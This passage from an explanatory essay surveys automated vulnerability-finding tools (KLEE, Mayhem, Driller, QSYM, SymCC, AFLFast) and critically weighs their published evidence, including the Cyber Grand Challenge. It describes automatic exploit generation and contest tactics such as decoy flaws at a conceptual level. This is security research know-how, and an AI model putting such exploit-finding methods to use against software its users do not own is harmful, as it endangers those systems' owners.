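|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13,717 | 300 | 281 |
| Independence only | 13,717 | 166 | 148 |
| Cache only | 8,174 | 177 | 156 |
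| Both | 699 | 20 | 10 |

Each technique alone saves a little under half the time, but together they cut it by a factor of 15. Removing irrelevant constraints makes many questions identical or nearly so, and the cache can then answer them.

Rizzi (2015), in *Discovery over Application*, made KLEE between 2 and 11 times faster by fixing performance bugs and adding optimisations that had since become standard. When a paper reports that a new technique is several times faster than KLEE, part of that gain may therefore come from performance bugs and missing optimisations in the copy of KLEE used for comparison.

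### Modelling files and system calls

The behavior of a program like `ls` depends on its arguments and also on what the operating system returns when it reads directories and files. If KLEE passed every such request to the real operating system, it could test the program only against whatever was on the disk at the time.

Cadar and colleagues therefore wrote models of about 40 system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, in some 2,500 lines of ordinary C. If a program opens a file by a known name, KLEE passes the request to the real system. If the name is an unknown, KLEE uses a simulated directory of files with unknown contents, and the user chooses how many files it holds. With one simulated file, the run splits into one path where the program opens that file and another where the request fails.

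KLEE models the environment at the level of system calls to keep the models few and simple. Programs usually reach the operating system through the C library, which has so many functions that modelling each one would have been tedious and error-prone. KLEE instead runs a real C library on top of the 40 modelled calls, so it tests the library too.

The models can also make system calls fail on purpose, such as a write to a full disk. Developers rarely test such cases. In the Coreutils experiment, simulating these failures raised total line coverage from 79.9% to 84.5%. Most of the gains were small, but coverage of `pwd`, which prints the name of the current directory, rose from 21.2% to 72.6%.

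### The 2008 experiments

Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE on all 89 stand-alone programs in Coreutils 6.10 for about an hour each. The resulting tests covered 84.5% of the programs' lines, excluding library code, while the developers' own tests, built up over fifteen years, covered 67.7%. KLEE's tests covered less than the developers' on only nine programs. They covered 100% of the lines in 16 programs and at least 62.6% in every program.

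They also compared KLEE with random testing on 15 of the programs, picked at random. On average, random tests covered less code than the developers' tests, and KLEE covered more than either. Running 44% more random tests added only about one percentage point to average coverage, because random testing soon finds the easy cases and then repeats them. On 11 of the 15 programs, KLEE finished paths at worst a few times more slowly than random testing, because it runs the shared beginning of many paths only once.

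KLEE found ten fatal bugs in Coreutils, more than the total number of crashing bugs users had reported in 2006, 2007 and 2008. Three of them dated from 1992 or earlier. One was in `pr`, which lays out files for printing. To replace a tab with spaces, `pr` calculates the number of spaces as the tab width minus the remainder of the current position divided by that width. Backspaces in a file can push the position below zero, which in C can make the remainder negative and the number of spaces larger than the tab width. With a tab width of 8, the program could write 15 characters into a buffer with room for 8.

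KLEE found 56 serious bugs in more than 452 programs. Ten were in Coreutils, 24 in BusyBox (a compact set of similar commands for small devices), 21 in MINIX and one in HiStar, a research operating system. The Coreutils developers confirmed the bugs and fixed them within two days, except for one they had already fixed in an unreleased version. The MINIX developers had not replied when the paper appeared, so more than a third of the 56 bugs lacked confirmation from a maintainer. Cadar and colleagues called only the HiStar bug a security vulnerability, because a check that should have stopped a program from reaching memory outside its own area failed for very large numbers.

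### Why they tested every program

Earlier work on symbolic execution, including the group's own, had usually reported results on a few programs chosen by the researchers, often without coverage figures. Such results show that a tool can work but not how often, because the researchers may have picked the programs on which it did best or adjusted it until it did well on those few. Cadar and colleagues made both much harder by testing all 89 programs and publishing the worst results along with the best. They used the same command for nearly all of them, so a reader could expect roughly the same performance on another program of that kind.

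They did, however, rerun eight programs with larger inputs after seeing poor coverage, and edit `sort` to shrink a buffer that was causing problems for the solver. They also chose the suite. *How is Dynamic Symbolic Execution Different from Manual Testing?* (Wang, Zhang and Tanofsky, 2015) describes KLEE as specially tuned for Coreutils.

The BusyBox results partly address this. On 75 of its utilities, KLEE covered 90.5% of lines, against 44.8% for the developers' tests. However, BusyBox does much the same jobs as Coreutils, and many of its programs seem to have had no tests. The programs were also small, and all but ten of the Coreutils had fewer than about 6,000 executable lines, even counting the library code they used. So although the experiment is good evidence about small command-line tools, it is weak evidence about a program like a web browser.

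### False positives and replay

In principle, KLEE reports no false positives. It translates each instruction into bit-exact constraints, whereas Coverity's analysis approximates what a program does. If the program is deterministic, and KLEE and its models are correct, then running the real program on the input the solver generates for an error must follow the same path and produce the same error.

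These conditions did not always hold. Some programs were non-deterministic, meaning they could behave differently on the same input, and KLEE and its models had bugs of their own. Both problems led to false reports. Cadar and colleagues do not say how many, so KLEE's false discovery rate cannot be calculated and compared with Coverity's.

Rerunning each test outside KLEE, on the program built with an ordinary compiler, exposed the false reports. A small program called a replay driver turns the test into real files, directories and arguments, and starts the program. If the test includes a failing system call, a second utility intercepts the call and returns an error. A bug that does not appear in this run may come from KLEE rather than the program. A programmer can investigate the run with standard debugging tools.

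Cadar and colleagues also used replay to measure coverage, running the tests on the ordinary programs so that bugs in KLEE could not inflate the results, as Cadar (2009) pointed out in a talk. Replay made the reports easy to act on, and the Coreutils developers added versions of the tests to their own test suite.

Even when rerunning a test reproduces an error, someone still has to decide whether the error is worth reporting. Chen and colleagues found 87 distinct errors and reproduced all of them on the real programs. Most were undefined behaviour (operations whose result the C language does not specify), and many of those were harmless. A team member with eight years in software security picked 18 to report. Developers confirmed 12 and fixed nine. They didn't all agree about what counts as a bug. For example, the developers of one program fixed an integer overflow, while those of another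 left a similar one alone.

If KLEE's tests are this easy to check, KLEE might also be able to check static analysers' warnings. Busse, Gharat and colleagues (2022) tried this with two free analysers, Clang Static Analyzer and Infer, in *Combining Static Analysis Error Traces with Dynamic Symbolic Execution (Experience Paper)*. They made KLEE favour paths that followed the steps listed in each warning (its trace). On 55 bugs they had planted in Coreutils, KLEE needed 503 minutes in total with this guidance and 2,077 without it. Most of the time, though, the bug's location alone helped as much as the full trace.

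On the real programs that KLEE could handle, the team had almost nothing to confirm, because the analysers found no bugs, gave almost only false positives, or found kinds of bugs that KLEE does not look for. In *Revisiting the Combination of Static Analysis Error Traces and Dynamic Symbolic Execution*, Xu, Zhang and Pu (2025) repeated the work, got much better performance after minor changes, and concluded that the traces are useful after all.

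Even a better version of this filter could confirm warnings but not rule them out. If KLEE triggers the bug, the warning is true, but if it does not, the warning may be false or KLEE may have run out of time before it reached the right path.

### Unexplored paths and wrong answers

KLEE often runs out of time. When it stopped on the Coreutils, about 30% of the paths it had started were still unfinished. Incomplete models also kept coverage low in short runs on all 279 BusyBox tools and 84 MINIX tools, though KLEE still found many bugs. It can prove that no input on a given path will cause a certain error, but the proof does not apply to paths it has not explored.

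The other main limit, which `bad_abs` illustrates, is that KLEE cannot tell what a program should print. It detects low-level errors, such as reading outside an object, and violations of *assertions*, which are conditions that a programmer has written into the code and that must hold whenever the program reaches them. A developer's test usually compares the output with the right answer, so running a line in a KLEE test checks less than running it in a typical hand-written one. The coverage figures therefore make KLEE look slightly better than it is.

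Cadar and colleagues used a second program as the source of right answers. Many programs have more than one implementation, such as an old and a new version, or a simple one and a fast one. A programmer can give both the same unknown input and assert that their results are equal. KLEE then searches each path for an input on which they differ. If it finds none, it has proved that the two agree on that path. If it finishes every path without finding one, it has proved that they agree on all inputs. Comparing `bad_abs` with a correct version would expose the fault.

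Cadar and colleagues compared 67 of the Coreutils with their BusyBox counterparts, which should behave alike because both sets aim to follow the same standard. In BusyBox, `comm`, which compares two files, treated two different files as identical, and `tee`, which copies its input to a file, could loop forever. The developers promptly fixed these errors. Most of the other mismatches in the published sample came from features that one version lacked. A mismatch is a real difference, but a person still has to decide which program is wrong, if either is. The comparison also can't reveal a mistake that both programs share.

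### KLEE today

KLEE is still in active use, mostly as a base for other research tools. Cadar (2024), in *Workshop Introduction*, counted 286 publications and systems that build on it. He listed Baidu, Fujitsu, Google, Samsung and NASA's Ames Research Center among the organisations that had used or experimented with KLEE. Some of the uses, such as repairing programs or detecting cheating in online games, have little to do with finding bugs. The fifth KLEE Workshop was scheduled for October 2026 in Munich, with AI testing agents among its listed topics.

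KLEE 3.1, released in February 2024, also reduces one source of unpredictable results. Its default memory allocator is deterministic, so it places data at the same addresses from one run to the next (KLEE, 2024).

Industry has mostly preferred fuzzing to symbolic execution. In the abstract of a 2024 keynote published by Imperial College London, Tomasz Kuchta of Samsung attributed this preference to the complexity of symbolic execution and the difficulty of scaling it to large programs. AFLFast's developers have compared fuzzing directly with KLEE.

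A recent method by Chen and colleagues addresses the scaling problem by having a language model mark lines of code that look dangerous. KLEE then favours paths that lead to those lines. The results depend heavily on the model. With four of the seven models they tried, the method found 87 distinct errors. With the other three it found between 54 and 60, well below the 81 found by KLEE's own random path selection, which uses no language model.

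*Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite a program so that KLEE can explore it more easily. In a program that reads image files, for example, the model put a fixed limit on a loop and removed a line that only printed a message. The rewritten program no longer behaves exactly like the original, so a crash in it is weak evidence of a bug in the original. *Symbolon* therefore uses the rewritten program only to generate tests, which it runs on the original. Over 32 programs, this raised KLEE's line coverage by a factor of 3.69 on average. The same approach, used with a separate symbolic-execution tool for the Linux kernel, found 21 previously unknown bugs, which the team reported to the kernel's maintainers.

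## Mayhem: reporting only bugs shown to be exploitable

A KLEE test proves that a program fails, but someone still has to work out whether the failure matters. Mayhem, a symbolic execution system from Carnegie Mellon University, tries to settle this by reporting a bug only after it has produced a working exploit that takes control of the program. In *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (2012), Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues justified this rule by pointing to Ubuntu's bug database, which listed more than 90,000 open bugs at the time. They argued that developers should fix the exploitable ones first.

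### Proof as a condition for reporting

Mayhem builds up a path condition as KLEE does. Where the program looks vulnerable, it adds constraints describing what must be true for an attacker to gain control, then uses the solver to look for an input that satisfies both the path condition and these constraints. If there is one, Mayhem reports the bug and attaches the input. Otherwise it reports nothing and keeps searching.

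A developer needs to know that a reported bug exists and that it is serious. A static analyser's warning is evidence that the bug exists, and a reproducer proves it. Mayhem produces a working exploit, which is evidence of both, and a developer can check it by running it, without trusting the analysis that produced it. Cha and colleagues call the system sound, meaning that all its reports are true. The drawback is that Mayhem reports nothing when it cannot prove a bug exploitable, just as when there is no bug.

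"Exploitable" also has a narrower meaning here than it may suggest. Mayhem did not try to bypass two standard operating-system protections, which Cha and colleagues thought would probably stop its attacks. Its exploits show that an input can take control of the program, but not whether an attacker could supply that input. In 20 of the paper's 29 test cases, the input was a command-line argument or an environment variable (a setting that a program inherits when it starts). The person who starts the program normally chooses both, so an attack through them gains something only if the program has more privileges than that person, as the X Window System did, or if someone else can influence the values.

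### Trading memory for speed

KLEE keeps its unfinished paths in memory, and when memory runs short it stops splitting runs, so it can miss interesting paths. Other systems, such as Microsoft's SAGE, follow one path at a time. They need little memory, but they restart the program for every new path and repeat the slow symbolic execution of everything before the new part.

Mayhem starts out like KLEE, keeping many paths in memory. Once memory use or the number of active paths reaches a limit, it picks a path, saves its path condition to disk with the information needed to return to the same point, and discards the rest of that path's state. These *checkpoints* averaged about 30 KB. After finishing the paths still in memory, Mayhem loads a checkpoint and runs the program on an input that satisfies the saved condition. This run reaches the saved point quickly because it needs no solver or symbolic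 execution, and the search continues from there.

Cha and colleagues measured the two extremes on `echo`, a small program that prints its arguments, with six unknown bytes of input. Exploring every path took about 25 seconds with all of them in memory, and 1,400 seconds when Mayhem wrote a checkpoint at every branch. Some of that 56-fold difference came from details of their implementation. In an hour on a Windows program, the mixed method was ten times faster than following one path at a time, and they put the general gain at two to ten times. The mixed method is no faster than keeping every path in memory when all the paths fit, so it helps on programs too big for that.

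Mayhem also saved time by running most of the program normally. In 24 Linux programs, more than 95% of the instructions did not depend on the input, and skipping symbolic execution for them made Mayhem about eight times faster.

Mayhem also works on compiled programs, without source code. On 25 of the Coreutils, mostly the smallest ones, its tests covered an average of 97.56% of the code, roughly as much as KLEE covers with the source.

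### The 29 test programs

Mayhem demonstrated an exploitable flaw in all 29 programs the paper reports on, 22 for Linux and seven for Windows. The fastest run took about two seconds and the slowest almost four hours. But Cha and colleagues had downloaded these programs because they were vulnerable. Public advisories already described the flaws in 26 of them, and only two of the 29 flaws were new. So these results are weak evidence of how often Mayhem would find a flaw in a program picked at random, or how long it would search without finding one.

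In many runs the researchers also narrowed Mayhem's search by describing the input in advance, and the paper lists what they supplied for each program.

| Information supplied | Linux programs | Windows programs | New flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input known to crash the program | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| The beginning of an input | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the length of the input | 14 | 0 | 2 |

In the ten runs that began with a crashing input, somebody had already found the bug. Mayhem showed that the crash was exploitable, which is valuable for triage. The evidence that Mayhem can find flaws comes mainly from the 14 runs that were given only an input length. Even there, 12 of the flaws were already known, and anyone who has read an advisory has a good idea of which input to vary and how long to make it.

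Cha and colleagues tested how much Mayhem depended on being given part of the crashing input by supplying less and less of it for six programs. In most cases there was a sudden threshold, where removing a single character could keep Mayhem from finding the bug within the time limit. Results from runs with hints are therefore hard to extrapolate to runs without them.

### What the rule leaves unreported

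The 2012 version of Mayhem could demonstrate only two kinds of flaw, both of which let an attacker redirect the program's execution. Information leaks were left for future work, so it could not have reported a bug like Heartbleed, which exposed the contents of memory without letting an attacker control the program.

The same group later measured how much a strict rule filters out. In *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (2014), Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues ran a successor, MergePoint, on 33,248 programs from Debian, a widely used version of Linux, for less than 15 minutes per experiment. It found 11,687 distinct crashing bugs. In 224 cases the input had overwritten data that controls where the program goes next, so the bug was probably exploitable, and the team confirmed that 152 were. Reporting only those 152 would have left out almost 99% of the bugs. Many of the omitted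 bugs were surely minor, but the rule treats a harmless bug the same as a dangerous one that the tool can't exploit.

Mayhem also misses bugs that its search never reaches. Avgerinos and colleagues give a seven-line program that counts how often the letter B occurs in 100 characters and fails if the count is exactly 75. Each character doubles the number of paths, for a total of 2¹⁰⁰. Neither Mayhem nor KLEE found the bug in an hour. MergePoint found it in 47 seconds because it can describe both sides of a simple branch in a single formula instead of splitting the run. This technique, *veritesting*, raised the number of bugs found in a set of 1,023 programs from 76 to 148.

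### Twelve hundred crashes for Debian

The Mayhem researchers ran the tool on about 23,000 Debian programs and found thousands of crashes. In June 2013 they set out to report crashes, this time whether or not they had shown them to be exploitable.

In *Reporting 1.2K crashes* (2013), the Mayhem Team asked Debian's developers for advice before filing any bug reports. The team had limited itself to one crash per program and five per package, and had rerun every crash on a fresh installation. Each report came with the input that caused the crash. In *Bug report on xnest* (2013), a notice to the maintainers of one package, the team put the total at 1,182 crashes and gave the maintainers two weeks to assess the bug before it became public.

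The developers questioned how serious the bugs were and how much work the reports would create. Paul Tagliamonte (2013) pointed to a small tool that crashed because it trusted a setting its user controls. He agreed that this was a bug, but was troubled by the report's "security" tag and asked what would stop such reports from flooding Debian's security team. Marc Haber (2013) expected that most of the bugs belonged to the outside projects whose software Debian packages, and asked how those projects would avoid getting the same report from every Linux distribution. The Mayhem Team had no firm answer yet, but suggested keeping only one report open per project at a time.

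The people who assign CVE numbers, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities, had a parallel discussion. Russ Allbery (2013) guessed that the vast majority of the crashes were not security issues under any reasonable assumptions about attackers. Steven Christey (2013), giving his own opinion, questioned whether even proof of exploitability would settle the matter. Someone who can already run programs on a machine gains nothing from a flaw that only lets them run code with the privileges they already have. This objection seems right, and it also applies to Mayhem's original rule. A demonstration can show what an input does to a program, but knowing who controls the input requires knowing how people use the program.

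Alexandre Rebert (2013), who led the reporting, confirmed that most of the bugs had no security implications. Mayhem had produced only "a couple of exploits" from the crashes. He thought the maintainers could best judge the rest, but admitted that leaving the burden on them was unsatisfying. *Mayhem finds 1200 bugs* (Edge, 2013) reported that the team had decided to drop the security tag, yet described every crash as able to run arbitrary code. That was true of the reports in the 2012 paper but not of these, and anyone who knew the paper could easily have made the same mistake.

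By 2014 the team had reported 1,043 crashes, and nobody had marked any of them as unreproducible. Debian had fixed 162 by then, and the 2016 version of *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* gave the number as 229, or 22%. So although the false discovery rate was about zero, most of the reports did not lead to a fix, at least in the first few years. Avgerinos and colleagues estimated that each distinct crash would have cost 28 cents in rented computing, and wrote that most of their own time went on practical problems such as identifying the right developer.

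### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Mayhem's next test was the Cyber Grand Challenge, where a referee could check every proof automatically. DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched the challenge in 2013. DARPA (2016) described the aim as speeding up the development of systems that find, assess and patch vulnerabilities before attackers can use them. Reuters' *Geeks win millions for teaching computers to battle each other* (2016) put the cost at $55 million.

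The organisers wrote new programs for the contest and planted vulnerabilities in them, so no competitor could know the flaws in advance. In the qualifying round, each system had 24 hours to analyse 131 programs. For each program, it could submit a repaired version and a *proof of vulnerability*, which in this round meant an input that crashed the original. Driller's developers also used these programs to test their tool.

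Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped to design. The final put seven systems against each other for 96 rounds. Each ran its own copies of the same programs, and could attack its rivals' copies and patch its own. A proof now had to do more than cause a crash. It had to make the program crash with particular values that the system had agreed with the referee, or read out secret data that changed each time the program started. For each program in each round, the score was

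availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the program or slowed it down. Security was 2 if no rival had proved a flaw in the system's copy, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of rivals against whom the system's own proof worked. A system whose program worked perfectly and had not been broken, and whose proof succeeded against three of its six rivals, would score 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.

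Failed proofs carried no penalty, so some systems submitted them freely. One guessed at the secret data and was right once. A maintainer would not tolerate that, but here a machine did all the checking. Another team added to its patches a fake flaw that looked exploitable in common analysis tools but was unreachable on the contest's hardware. Several rivals wasted attacks on it. Their systems had found a weakness that was real where they ran the program, but the referee rejected the proofs because the program behaved differently on the contest's hardware.

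The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, with the machines cut off from their makers. Mayhem, entered by the researchers' company ForAllSecure, won with 270,042 points and took the $2 million prize. Xandra, from a team called TECHx, came second with 262,036, and Shellphish's Mechanical Phish came third with 254,452, as Communications of the ACM reported.

The score data make the win look less impressive. fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, calculated that a system that did nothing would have scored about 258,500, enough for third place. This assumes that the attacks that worked on at least one competitor, and only those, would have worked on the idle system. Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because it was receiving data too slowly. By fuzyll's round-by-round figures, it gained about 11,200 of its 11,500-point lead over the idle system in rounds 7 to 25.

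Doing nothing scored so well partly because installing a patch took a program offline for a round, and some patches damaged the programs they were meant to protect. Successful attacks were also rare. Price and colleagues report that the systems proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 sets of programs, although every set contained at least one. The systems may have found more, since a proof counted only if it worked on a rival's copy, which the rival might already have patched. Still, this is one of the few results in the field with a known number of bugs to find. The systems also had little time for each set, which by fuzyll's data was in play for only about 17 of the 96 rounds on average.

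Mayhem then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge, had told DARPA that any result other than last place would be shocking, and Mayhem finished last of the 15 teams. DARPA later held a successor contest for systems that use large language models.

After the Cyber Grand Challenge, ForAllSecure returned to testing real software. *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, by one of its engineers, describes testing `objdump`, an already heavily fuzzed tool for inspecting compiled programs. About 60 hours of testing found more than ten new bugs. The engineer reported only one or two per file format at a time and waited for the fixes, so that he wouldn't count a single mistake several times. He credits the result to combining fuzzing and symbolic execution, which he says several teams in the challenge had found to work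 better than either alone.

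## Driller: fuzzing with help from a constraint solver

Driller combines the fuzzer AFL with angr, an open source symbolic execution engine. When AFL stops making progress, angr solves for inputs that let it advance. Like Mayhem, Driller works on compiled programs without their source code. Its developers, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, belonged to Shellphish, whose Mechanical Phish came third in the Cyber Grand Challenge. They published the design in February 2016, six months before the final.

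### Exact checks and compartments

Stephens and colleagues distinguish *general* input, which can take many valid values, from *specific* input, which must take one of very few. For example, a program might read a command name and then its parameters. A fuzzer is unlikely to guess the name, but once it has the name it can quickly try many parameters. Symbolic execution easily recovers the name by solving the comparison, but can run into path explosion in the code that handles the parameters.

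Checks for specific input therefore divide a program into *compartments*. Fuzzing explores the code within a compartment well but often needs a solver to get into the next one.

AFL's feedback doesn't help it pass a check for an exact value, because a number that is off by one takes the same branch as a number that is off by a million. Neither produces a new jump, so AFL doesn't keep the closer number to mutate further.

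Some earlier tools got past such checks by removing them. TaintScope, for instance, cut checksum tests out of the program before fuzzing it, which can cause false crashes. Driller avoids this source of false positives by finding inputs that pass the checks in the unmodified program.

### From fuzzer to solver and back

Driller first runs AFL alone. It treats AFL as stuck once AFL has made a number of mutations proportional to the input's length without finding a new jump. Driller then gives the engine the inputs that AFL saved for being the first to make a particular jump or to repeat a loop roughly a certain number of times.

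The engine runs the program symbolically on each saved input, with every input byte constrained to its actual value so that there is only one path to follow. At each branch, it checks whether the other side would lead to a jump that AFL has never made. If so, it temporarily removes the constraints on individual bytes but keeps the conditions for reaching that branch. It adds the condition for taking the other side, and the solver looks for an input that satisfies them all. The engine then continues along the original path.

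Stephens and colleagues illustrate this by changing the program that counts the letter B, which neither KLEE nor Mayhem could solve. Their version fails only if exactly 25 of 100 characters are B and a separate 32-bit number has one particular value. AFL tracks roughly how many Bs there are, not their positions, so it can work towards 25, but it then gets stuck on the 32-bit number. The engine traces an input that already has 25 Bs, and the solver fills in the number.

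The engine also explores a little way beyond each new branch, because exact checks often have several parts and an input that passed only the first would leave AFL stuck again immediately. Driller then adds the new inputs to AFL's queue and fuzzing resumes. The cycle repeats until the program crashes.

Some programs send the user a random number and expect it back. Driller fixes the random seed during fuzzing so that this number is the same on every run. After a crash, the engine works out which bytes of the input must copy the program's output. Without this step, the input would reproduce the crash only with that seed.

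The cycle breaks down if a program first checks a hash, a number computed from the rest of the input, and then tests that input for exact values. Almost any mutation makes the hash wrong, so AFL cannot help and Driller has to rely on symbolic execution alone. Driller can also miss checks that share code. If a program compares several commands with the same function, the jumps inside that function are no longer new after the first comparison, so the engine does not try to solve for them again.

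### A program that expects a mode number

One of the contest programs models electrical circuits. It first reads a 32-bit mode number, which must be 13,980 to build a circuit or 809,110 to examine one. AFL got stuck there almost at once, after reaching only 58 *basic blocks* (stretches of code with no branches). The engine traced the saved inputs and produced new ones that selected each mode.

AFL soon got stuck at another exact check, and a second call to the engine got it through. AFL then found 271 more blocks by itself, in code that parses the circuit description. A third call produced inputs that added particular components, such as a circuit breaker of exactly 15 or 20 amps, and reached another 74 blocks. AFL mutated these inputs until one triggered a bug in the code that handles breakers, about two and a quarter hours after the start.

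Neither technique crashed this program on its own. AFL never reached the later compartments, and symbolic execution ran into path explosion almost immediately in the code that processes input.

### The experiment on 126 contest programs

Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on programs from the contest's qualifying round. They left out five of the 131 because these involved several programs communicating with each other. They tested each of the other 126 for up to 24 hours, as in the contest, and stopped at its first crash, so the results count crashed programs rather than distinct bugs.

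Each program had four processor cores for fuzzing. All the programs shared a pool of 64 nodes for symbolic execution, which ran jobs in the order they arrived and limited each to an hour and 4 GB of memory. For comparison, the team also ran AFL without the solver on the same four cores, and ran a symbolic execution engine on its own. That engine drew heavily on Mayhem's ideas and used veritesting to limit path explosion.

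| Method | Programs crashed, out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| Fuzzing alone | 68 |
| At least one of these two | 71 |
| Driller | 77 |

AFL alone failed to crash 58 programs. It got stuck on 41 of them and kept finding new inputs for the other 17 without causing a crash. Driller used its symbolic execution engine on the 41 stuck programs and generated 101 new inputs across 13 of them. With these inputs, AFL crashed nine more programs. Symbolic execution alone had crashed three of the nine, so only Driller crashed the other six.

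The new inputs were useful mainly as starting points for more fuzzing. In the 13 programs, AFL's first run found an average of 28% of all the jumps that Driller eventually found. The engine found another 15%, and AFL found the remaining 57% by mutating the engine's inputs.

The team replayed every crash with the contest's own testing tools to confirm that it was repeatable, which removes false positives from the count. Every program had a planted flaw, so the 49 programs (39%) that Driller failed to crash give a partial count of its false negatives.

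### How much the solver added

Driller crashed 13% more programs than fuzzing alone, and 8% (six programs) more than the two separate methods combined. Stephens and colleagues concede that six may seem few, but argue that the bugs were deep in the code and that many needed several calls to the engine. This is a reasonable defence, since much more fuzzing would probably still miss a bug behind a 32-bit check. Driller had the 64 extra nodes, about 13% more hardware than the fuzzing run, but these would have done little to help AFL pass such a check.

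The contest's organisers wrote these programs to strain analysis tools, so exact checks may be more common in them than in ordinary software. Driller's total matched the top team's in the qualifying round, but Stephens and colleagues call this comparison only indicative, because the contestants had strict time limits and little room for error, while Driller's developers had extra time to prepare and refine their methods.

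In *Send Hardest Problems My Way*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on 118 of the programs, with three 12-hour runs. They gave each program two fuzzing instances, plus one instance of the engine when testing Driller. They also tested their own system, DigFuzz, which uses the same fuzzer and engine.

| System | Crashed in all three runs | In at least two | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
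| AFL | 68 | 70 | 73 |
| Driller | 67 | 71 | 75 |
| DigFuzz | 73 | 77 | 81 |

In a test by Zhao and colleagues, Driller's advantage over AFL almost disappeared and was smaller than the variation between AFL's own runs. They were promoting a competing system and gave Driller less computing power than its developers had used. But the solver helped with 13 programs in their test too, and the inputs it generated caused four or five crashes per run.

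They found two reasons why it did not help more. The engine took an average of 1,654 seconds, nearly half an hour, to process one input, so in 12 hours it got through only 7.1% of the inputs AFL had saved. It was also called only when the fuzzer was stuck, and a fuzzer can be blocked at an important check without counting as stuck, because it is still finding new code elsewhere.

This happened with the circuit program. AFL reached the check on the type of breaker but had plenty of other code to explore, so it did not get stuck until 903 seconds into the run. The engine then had 94 saved inputs to work through, and Driller needed 2,590 seconds to get past the check.

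DigFuzz runs the engine from the start and sends it the paths that AFL is least likely to find. It estimates the probability of each branch from how often AFL has taken it, and multiplies the probabilities along a path. For a branch that AFL has never taken in n visits, it uses 3/n, a standard statistical upper bound. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a path has branches with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, followed by a branch that AFL has not taken in 3,000 visits. The path's probability is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.000045, the lowest in the example, so it goes to the engine first. On the circuit program, DigFuzz reached the bug in 691 seconds. Driller's weak showing in this test therefore seems to come more from how it used the engine than from the idea of combining the two methods.

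A fuzzer can also get past some exact checks with much less computation. Zhao and colleagues tested four small Linux utilities with planted bugs, each behind a simple comparison with a four-byte value. In five hours AFL found two bugs and Driller found 29. When the team extracted the constants from the compiled programs and gave them to AFL, it found 259 without any solver. This works only if the required value appears in the program, so it fails if the program computes the value from the input, as with a hash.

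### Speed on ordinary software

Yun, Lee and colleagues (2018) reported in *QSYM* that systems combining fuzzing and symbolic execution did well on contest programs but struggled to scale to complex real software. In a test with no solving and only one path, Driller's engine was more than 321,000 times slower than running the program directly. Most of the delay came from emulating the program's instructions one after another, rather than from path explosion or solving, the usual explanations for slow symbolic execution.

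Yun and colleagues also tried Driller on 11 widely used open source programs and libraries, after adapting it to read files. It produced fewer than ten test cases on average in 30 minutes, and it could not handle five of the 11 because its models of system calls were missing or wrong. The engine supported only 22 of the 337 system calls in one version of Linux, and its model of a call that loads a file into memory returned empty memory. Zhao and colleagues had the same trouble with DigFuzz on more than 20 real programs, where the engine got through less than 10% of the branches in a run, on average, before it met an unsupported system call.

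QSYM, which Yun and colleagues built in response, runs most of the program directly on the processor, emulates only the instructions that depend on the input, and passes system calls to the real operating system. To compare it with Driller's engine, the team ran both without a fuzzer for five minutes on the 126 contest programs, starting from inputs known to trigger the flaws. QSYM covered more new code on 104 programs and Driller on 18. Driller did better where many branches sat close together near the start of a program. The test measured only how well each engine reached new code and didn't directly measure how well it found bugs.

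QSYM also takes shortcuts that would be unacceptable in a tool that reported the solver's answers directly. If it cannot satisfy the whole path condition, it solves only the last constraint, which may still work if the others do not matter. For example, `file`, a program that identifies file types, tests whether a byte is ordinary text and later tests whether the byte is 127, which marks a compiled program. No byte can pass both tests, so an input that is ordinary text leads to an impossible path condition. But the later test does not depend on the earlier one, so setting the byte to 127 works. A wrong guess wastes only one quick run, because the fuzzer finds no new code and discards the input without reporting it to a developer.

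Running for three hours on a single workstation, QSYM found 13 previously unknown bugs in eight programs that others had already fuzzed with AFL or OSS-Fuzz. In `file`, it built a valid compiled program from sample files that included none, and so reached a bug in the code that reads compiled programs. Good sample files reduce the need to build valid input this way. On libpng, a library for PNG images, AFL made little progress from a dummy text file because the library checks for an exact header, while QSYM passed the check and reached more than 20% of the code. AFL did far better when it started from real PNG images, which already contain the header.

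Poeplau and Francillon, in *Symbolic execution with SymCC*, went further and built symbolic execution into the program when compiling it. On the contest programs, SymCC was about ten times faster than QSYM on average. They left Driller out of the comparison because its Python engine was relatively slow. Unlike Driller, SymCC needs source code.

They also paired each engine with AFL on three real projects, in 30 runs of 24 hours each. SymCC covered significantly more code than QSYM on all three, and the gains were larger where its speed advantage was larger. On an old version of OpenJPEG, an image library, the extra coverage did not significantly change the number of crashes that AFL counted as unique. But in the current version, SymCC found two vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had missed despite routinely fuzzing the project. The maintainers confirmed and fixed both.

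## AFLFast: which inputs to mutate, and how to count bugs

Driller and QSYM pair AFL with a constraint solver, while AFLFast changes only how many altered copies AFL makes of each saved input and the order in which AFL takes those inputs from its queue. Its developers reported that it found at least ten times as many crashes as AFL. Two years later, another team used AFLFast to examine how fuzzing researchers measure such gains, and found that the usual measure greatly overstated them.

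### Most inputs follow the same few paths

Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2016), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, start from the observation that a fuzzer sends most of its inputs down the same few paths. For example, if a fuzzer testing libpng alters a valid image, there might be a 90% chance that the library rejects the result as invalid, and if it alters an invalid image, the chance might be 99.999%. So whatever the fuzzer starts from, most of its inputs soon end up on the path that rejects invalid images.

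"Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain" measured how AFL's inputs were spread across paths in `nm`, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program. AFL identifies a path by the set of jumps in a run and a rough count of each. After ten minutes, about 10% of the paths had each received between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs, while 30% had received just one. Inputs on the crowded paths were often invalid, while those on the rare paths were often valid and did something new.

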